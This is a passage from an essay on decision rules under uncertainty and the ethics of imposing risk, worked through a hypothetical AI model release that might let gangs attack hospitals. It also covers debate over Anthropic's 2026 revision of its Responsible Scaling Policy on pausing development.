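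Another response is to keep the conditions about splitting scenarios and adding options, and accept the consequences. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reports a result by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz that, under conditions of this sort, only the best and worst results of each option can matter. Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of the two. If *a* is the weight on the best result, the scores in the original table are 160*a* − 60 for a wide release, 90*a* − 30 for a limited one and 20*a* − 20 for none. No release scores highest when *a* is below 1/7, the limited release between 1/7 and 3/7, and the wide release above 3/7.

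Hurwicz's rule lets the company choose how optimistic to be, but it uses only the best and worst outcomes. The wide release's score would stay the same if it were worth −59 instead of 50 in the rival scenario. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof but finds this focus on the extremes too restrictive. A reader commenting below it suggests that the rule ignores the middle cases because someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weigh them.

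The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz goes further and argues that all rules for choosing without probabilities are terrible, and that any minimally rational person therefore assigns probabilities. The theorem supports using probabilities where there is some evidence for them, but it doesn't provide that evidence. Two people who both follow Schwarz may still assign 0.3 and 0.8 to the same scenario. Agreeing on a range may be enough to choose an option. If everyone accepts that *p* is between 0.2 and 0.5, and that the other two scenarios are equally likely, the wide release has the highest expected value throughout the range.

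### Finding out what a disagreement is about

Suppose two directors, Maria and David, both oppose any release. Maria uses expected value and thinks serious misuse is 80 per cent likely, while David uses maximin. They would react differently to a report showing that hardly any gangs are looking for such a model. If *p* fell to 0.2, Maria would switch to the wide release, which would be worth 48 points to her, but David would still choose no release. Asking each of them what they would choose if the chance were 20 per cent reveals this difference before anyone pays for the report.

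Many disagreements about a release are factual in this way. People can gather evidence about whether gangs are looking for the model, how much harm a limited release would prevent, whether a rival is nearly ready, and whether the company's choice would affect the rival's plans. They can also check whether the list leaves out an important scenario. These questions may be hard, but their answers do not depend on the decision rule.

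Disagreements about the values in the table are only partly factual, since directors who expect the same consequences can still give them different numbers of points. These differences can affect the ranking as much as the choice of rule does. If the wide release were worth 120 points in the beneficial scenario instead of 100, the limited release would have a largest regret of 60, and the wide release would rank first under minimax regret. The change would not affect the result under maximin.

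Manski recommends that society decide what counts as a good result and that researchers work out which states of the world are possible. This is sensible, but it leaves open who should choose the rule for ranking the options. He accepts that when no option dominates, nobody can claim to have found the optimal one, only a reasonable one. Researchers who recommend a single option have therefore chosen a rule on society's behalf, even if they don't state it.

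Some claims about decision rules are really about the situations in which people would use them. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend minimax regret for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. That reflects politicians' incentives and does not show that the rule leads to better decisions for the people affected. Whether a company should be especially cautious when those people are outsiders is a moral question.

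The directors may still be able to agree on an option without agreeing on a rule. If better monitoring reduced the limited release's loss under serious misuse from 30 points to 15, its worst result would be better than that of no release, and David would accept it. So would a colleague who uses minimax regret. Someone who uses equal weighting would still prefer the wide release, unless the company also raised the limited release's value in the beneficial scenario above 85 points, for example by vetting organisations faster.

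If no improvement brings them together, they have to choose a rule, preferably before they fill in the table. Once they know that maximin leads to no release and equal weighting to a wide one, each can pick the rule that gives the answer they already wanted. They should also fix the lists of options and scenarios in advance, since adding a rushed release or two more types of misuse can change the result under the same rule.

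## Which principle should rank options when others bear the harm

Maria and David can vote with the other directors on which rule to use, but the patients whose hospital might close have no vote. People who gamble with their own savings can use whatever rule suits them, whereas a company that exposes outsiders to harm owes them a justification. It could base that justification on expected utility, precaution, how the decision would look in hindsight, or the rights of the people exposed.

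### The argument from consistency

Expected utility is calculated like the expected values in the release case, with each result measured by how good or bad it is. Its defenders argue that anyone with consistent preferences already chooses this way. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that people do so if their preferences meet a few conditions. One condition is that they can rank all their prospects without going in circles. Another, independence, is that if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of A to a 10 per cent chance of B when the other 90 per cent is the same.

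A director who breaks the conditions can lose money. Suppose she prefers the limited release to none, the wide release to the limited one, and no release to the wide one. She would pay a little for each swap and end up back at her original option with less money.

Consistency alone does not protect outsiders, since a consistent director may care only about profit. The economist John Harsanyi partly solved this problem in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences and society's preferences meet the consistency conditions, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in it is. He showed that society must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities. If the weights are equal, a patient's loss counts as much as an equal loss to a shareholder.

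Hansson rejects expected utility as a general principle but accepts it for some decisions. If compulsory seat belts would reduce a country's road deaths from 400 a year to 300, and the aim is to save lives, the government has a strong reason to require them. With so many accidents, the results will be close to the average. He does not think the same argument works for a unique or very rare event.

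The main worry about expected utility is that tiny probabilities of enormous harm can determine the decision. Suppose serious misuse has a probability of 0.2, which makes the wide release worth 48 points, the limited one 26 and no release −10. Someone suggests that a wide release could also cause an epidemic worth minus a billion points. The wide release loses 1 point and still ranks first if the chance of an epidemic is one in a billion, but it loses 100 points and drops to last if the chance is one in ten million. The company has no evidence that could distinguish these two probabilities.

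One reply is to limit how badly any outcome can score. If the lowest possible score is −10,000 points, a one-in-ten-million chance of the worst outcome lowers an option's score by only a thousandth of a point. But beyond some number of deaths, further deaths would then hardly change the score. Another is to ignore very small probabilities, which works badly when many people do it. If 1,000 companies each ignored a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe every week, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe each year.

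It seems better to ask for some evidence of a mechanism before putting a scenario in the table and multiplying. Hansson's tests can help, because an equally unsupported story about a miracle cure would cancel the one about the epidemic. This leaves real but very small risks in the calculation, as it should. In the release case, the principle favours the wide release if serious misuse is less than about 54 per cent likely, but the company still has to estimate that probability.

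### When to plan for the worst

Precautionary principles tell people to act against a serious threat before they have proof of it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, defends a version that uses maximin, but only under four conditions, the first three of which he takes from John Rawls:

1. People have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to distrust the ones they have.
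2. They care little about what they could gain above the worst result of the most cautious option.
3. The other options could have unacceptable results.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Harsanyi had attacked maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). In his example, you live in New York and can take a dull, badly paid job there or a much better one in Chicago. You would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash, so under maximin you should take the dull job. Gardiner's conditions exclude this case because people know crashes are very rare and care a lot about having a better job.

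The release case probably fails the second condition, because the difference between −20 and 100 points matters to the company and its customers. If so, Gardiner's principle does not recommend withholding the model. But this depends on whose gains we count, and a patient who would get nothing from a wide release might say that all four conditions hold for her. If the possible harm were an epidemic, many more people could say the same.

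In *Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) makes a different objection, arguing that strong versions of precaution forbid every option, including doing nothing. A regulator that demands years of trials protects people from dangerous drugs, but other people die waiting for good ones. Precaution seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some of the dangers. Similarly, if the company withheld its model to protect hospitals, it would also prevent their security teams from using it to find weaknesses.

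Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) sets two requirements for proportionality. Consistency requires that the version of the precautionary principle that recommends a precaution does not also forbid it. Efficiency requires people to prefer the consistent precaution with the lowest cost.

Suppose the company rules out any option that could realistically lead to a loss above some limit. A limit of 15 points would rule out all three options, because even not releasing loses 20 points if a rival releases first. Steel would reject this version of the rule as inconsistent. With a limit of 25, not releasing is the only option left. With a limit of 40, the limited release also remains, and the company should prefer it because it gives up less.

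Steel's version therefore avoids Sunstein's paralysis, but limits of 25 and 40 are both consistent and lead to different choices, so someone still has to decide how serious a harm must be before the company should give up benefits to prevent it. The precautionary recital in the EU Code does not set that threshold either.

### Judging a choice from imagined futures

After an accident, Hansson observes, companies seldom say that it was an acceptable cost of maximising total utility. They usually admit that they should have done more, or blame someone else. He wants a method of choosing that people can still defend when things go wrong, and proposes hypothetical retrospection:

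1. For each option, look for the futures in which choosing it would be hardest to defend.
2. Imagine looking back from a point in each of these futures that allows a fair comparison. If one option pays €10,000 next month and the other is a lottery drawn in a year, look back after a year.
3. Judge the choice against its alternatives, by the values you hold now and by what you had good reason to believe when you chose.
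4. Choose an option that is morally permissible from every one of these viewpoints.
5. If there is none, choose the option whose greatest violation of moral requirements is smallest.

The last step has the same form as minimax regret. If *f(a, v)* is how seriously option *a* violates moral requirements from viewpoint *v*, we find the largest *f(a, v)* for each option and pick the option with the lowest maximum. But *f* is a moral judgement that already takes the probabilities into account, whereas regret in decision theory is a difference between two results.

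Ordinary regret is also different, because it can depend on information that nobody had at the time. You may regret turning down shares in a risky company that later made its owners rich, even though turning them down was sensible. Hansson describes a factory owner who fits an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. If no fire occurs, the owner can still defend the alarm, because there might have been one. If a fire does occur, he may wish he had bought a much more expensive sprinkler system, but still think he was right not to, because a fire was unlikely and the money was needed elsewhere.

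For the company, the hardest cases might be these:

| Option | When it is hardest to defend | What the company could say |
|---|---|---|
| Wide release | A gang has used the model to shut down hospitals | Misuse seemed unlikely, and many people stood to gain |
| Limited release | A vetted organisation has let the gang use its account | The company checked every organisation and monitored its use |
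| No release | The model would have been harmless, and useful research never happened | Nobody could rule out the gang, and a later release was still possible |

The defence of the wide release is weak, because the company knew that a limited release would halve the harm. The other two defences are better. Withholding the model has the largest regret in the table, 100 points, but it may still be permissible if nobody had a right to the model and the company had good reason to worry.

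So the procedure may leave the company with two permissible options and no way to rank them. Hansson accepts this. He offers a framework for moral argument rather than a complete theory, and he does not think people always have to do what is morally best. His answer is reasonable when several choices would be fine. It is less helpful to directors who have to pick one, although they could use expected utility to choose among the permissible options.

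The verdicts also depend on the moral views people bring to the procedure. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, programmed a version for machines and illustrated it with a choice between an apple and a coin toss that might win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can still say it was a good chance to take, whereas someone who takes the apple has missed that chance. So the coin is easier to defend, unless the person believes gambling is wrong.

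When no option passes from every viewpoint, Kolker and colleagues choose the one that is most acceptable in its most probable futures. Hansson's fifth step differs in a way that matters to outsiders. If misuse is unlikely, the first rule could favour the wide release, because that release usually turns out well. Under Hansson's step, the company must look at the future in which its choice wrongs people most.

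Hansson argues that imagining the accident makes people take it more seriously, in reply to the objection that the mental journey into the future adds nothing because people judge the choice by what they already know and value. But imagining the accident may also distort their judgement. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a nineteenth-century war had ended thought the ending had been easier to foresee than people who did not know. Directors who picture a closed hospital may similarly decide that they should have expected it. Writing down their probabilities first would help here too.

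Hansson also thinks that uncertainty usually gives people more freedom to choose between options. A doctor who knows that one drug cures 80 per cent of patients and another 70 per cent should probably prescribe the better one, but if these figures are unreliable, she may choose either. For model releases, this principle could reward ignorance, because a company that never tested its model would have more permissible options than one that did. A company should get this freedom only for uncertainty that it could not reasonably have reduced.

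### Benefits for some, risks for others

Expected utility adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. In everyday morality, I may not damage your property just because a third person would gain more than you lose. Hansson extends this to risk. He thinks everyone has a right not to have others expose them to a risk of harm, but that good enough reasons can override that right.

Without such exceptions, nobody could drive a car or light a stove. Hansson considers asking whether an average person would accept the risk if they bore all the harm and got all the benefits, but he rejects this test as too permissive. Some people are more cautious than average, and other people's willingness to take a risk is no reason to impose it on them. He proposes instead that a risk is acceptable if it is part of a reciprocal system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.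 For example, you may expose me to the danger of your driving because I may expose you to the danger of mine, and we are both better off.

We can apply this to the release case by separating the patients' share of the points. Suppose serious misuse has a probability of 0.2 and all the harm from it falls on patients. If there is no misuse, patients get an average of 10 points from a wide release. They get 20 from a limited one, because the company gives hospitals priority and helps them repair their networks. The averages are then:

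| Option | Patients | Everyone, including patients |
|---|---|---|
| Wide release | −4 | 48 |
| Limited release | 10 | 26 |
| No release | −2 | −10 |

The wide release is best overall but leaves patients worse off than no release does. The limited release helps everyone else less, but patients gain from it too. On Hansson's account, the company could justify the limited release to patients much more easily. But their gain is an average, and a patient whose hospital is too small to have a security team may bear the risk without the benefit.

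The company could offer to compensate patients out of the large overall gain from a wide release. This might work for cancelled appointments, but not for deaths. The company could also ask for consent, but van de Poel noted that asking everyone would give each person a veto. Elected bodies or patients' organisations could consent on patients' behalf, which is weaker than individual consent but better than leaving the decision to the company.

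Hansson's principle requires the company to give a reason whether the benefit is large or small, but does not define exactly how much benefit is enough to override the right. If a wide release would lead to a cure for a common cancer, most people would probably accept a very small additional risk to hospital patients, even if those particular patients gained nothing. They might not accept that risk if the release only made office work faster.

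### Compared with what?

The patients' results also depend on what we compare them with. Suppose a rival has already published a model that lets the gang do 55 points of harm, whatever the company decides. Patients now average −11 with no release. If a wide release still gives them −4, it makes them 7 points better off, although it is no safer than before. Serious misuse after a wide release does 60 points of harm in total, but the release adds only 5 of those points to the harm the rival's model already allows.

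The company also has to count only the benefits its release adds. If the rival's model allows the attack, it probably does much of the useful work too. Suppose patients would get nine tenths of their benefit from the rival's model anyway. The wide release then adds 0.8 points of benefit and 1 point of expected harm, so it leaves them slightly worse off again. A developer who counts only the added harm but all of the benefit will make almost any release look good.

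Measuring only added risk has another problem when every developer does it. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and a gang needs only one of them to carry out an attack. Each company correctly notes that if the other four release, its own release adds no risk. All five release, and the attack takes place, although the companies could have prevented it by all withholding their models. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to judge an act only by its own effects, because it may be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm people.

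A company that ignores its rivals may achieve nothing by holding back. Added risk is the right measure for predicting what the company's decision will change, provided it includes the effect on other developers. Absolute risk is the right measure for deciding whether the public faces too much danger and whether governments should step in. How much a company may add to a danger that it thinks nobody should be creating is a moral question.

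### Anthropic's change of policy on pausing

Anthropic faced this question when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The first version, from 2023, consisted of if-then commitments, such as requiring stricter safeguards if a model could help people make biological weapons. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not introduce the required safeguards in time. Anthropic has since dropped that commitment but kept its existing safeguards.

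Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the old version aimed to make the absolute risk from the company's own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It changed the policy partly because of a scenario in which a careful developer pauses and the others do not. Those with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

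Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave further reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Governments had acted slowly. Some safeguards for future models, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might also be impossible for one company to achieve.

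The new policy still calls for delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with a similarly capable model can make such an argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In the most difficult case, which falls between these two, a careless competitor is close behind and Anthropic does not promise to stop.

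The company does promise to explain its reasoning. If it proceeds partly because it would add little to an already high industry-wide risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe the benefits of going ahead. When this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the decision.

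The old commitment was never quite unconditional. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. By their account, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if others did not match them, and now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead.

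They worry that Anthropic has become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other developers will use the change as an excuse. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which the company admits to high risk and then justifies a release would attract much less attention. On balance, though, they prefer honesty about the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. They also think the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could have harmed the company so much.

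Other critics focus on the broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), welcomes the company's openness but argues that people had relied on its commitments, and that breaking them makes future cooperation between developers and governments harder. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, asks readers of his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* to judge changes on their merits, without presuming that change is bad. A commenter on the post objects that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment.

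Karnofsky is right that a bad policy does not become good because a company once promised to follow it. But a promise to stop is meant for the time when stopping would hurt the company and it can think of reasons to continue. If people chose jobs or opposed stricter laws because they trusted the promise, the company has a further reason to keep it, even if the new policy would have been better from the start. An independent body that could refuse changes would make such promises more credible.

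Anthropic's argument also depends on a comparison that nobody can observe, made by people with a strong interest in the answer. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic's safeguards and example prevented 20 points of harm, but competition with it brought forward 25 points of harm from other developers, the world would be better off without it.

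Amodei now wants to slow AI development, though he still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to improve its protections, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. So a developer can hold back alone without having promised to, at least briefly. But we can infer little from a six-week delay about whether it would wait a year while a competitor overtook it.

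Amodei also proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and limit the speed of development. If such a law applied to every developer, the choice of baseline would matter much less, because no rival could cause the harm that a careful company avoided.

### Whose values count

Applying any of these principles requires facts, and deciding which facts to accept can involve values. Richard Rudner argued this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

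Anthropic's biology tests were ambiguous about whether a model is dangerous. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that the model is dangerous, its safeguards will block some legitimate research, but if it wrongly concludes that the model is safe, people may die. By applying the safeguards without waiting for proof, Anthropic has judged the second mistake to be worse.

One reply is that scientists can report a probability and let others decide, without accepting or rejecting anything themselves. Rudner anticipated this and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.2 has accepted the claim that it is 0.2. The reply is also impractical, because an adviser who attached a probability to every reading from every instrument would be no use to anyone. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains that people reduce uncertainty by fully believing some things, because this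 keeps their picture of the world manageable.

Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) offers a better reply. Scientists can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. If they cannot establish that the chance of misuse is 0.2, they may be able to say that it lies between 0.05 and 0.5, or only that they cannot rule misuse out. They can then let the decision-makers choose how cautious to be.

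This is good advice for the company's experts. They can report a range and its assumptions instead of saying "the model is safe", which hides a judgement about acceptable risk. But the range may be too wide to choose between the options. And if the experts study only attacks on banks, they can describe their results perfectly and still leave the hospitals out. Betz's argument is about how scientists report their findings, but somebody's values still determine what they investigate.

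In *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) argue that official risk assessments have serious flaws. They want more people to take part at this earlier stage, and propose scenario-writing as a way to make assessments more inclusive and more attentive to the settings in which people use AI. An earlier poster on the method, *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2024), emphasises the lived experience of affected groups. In Fröhling et al. (2026), AI agents generate a wide range of risks and experts judge them. This may produce more scenarios, but the agents will not be among those harmed when the hospital's network fails.

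A nurse who writes a scenario might know that her ward goes back to paper records when the computers stop, and that nobody can then check patients' allergies. The company's security experts could easily miss this. But she may know very little about what the model can do, so someone with technical knowledge should check that part of her story. The number of stories should not decide the result, which is what would happen if every story were weighted equally.

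Writing a scenario also gives the nurse no power over the release. The company could invite her and the patients' representatives to help set the limit on acceptable harm before anyone knows which option it will rule out. It could also publish its answer to each serious objection before deciding. If it then chose the wide release, the patients could at least see which of their reasons it had rejected and go to a regulator while there was still time to stop the release.
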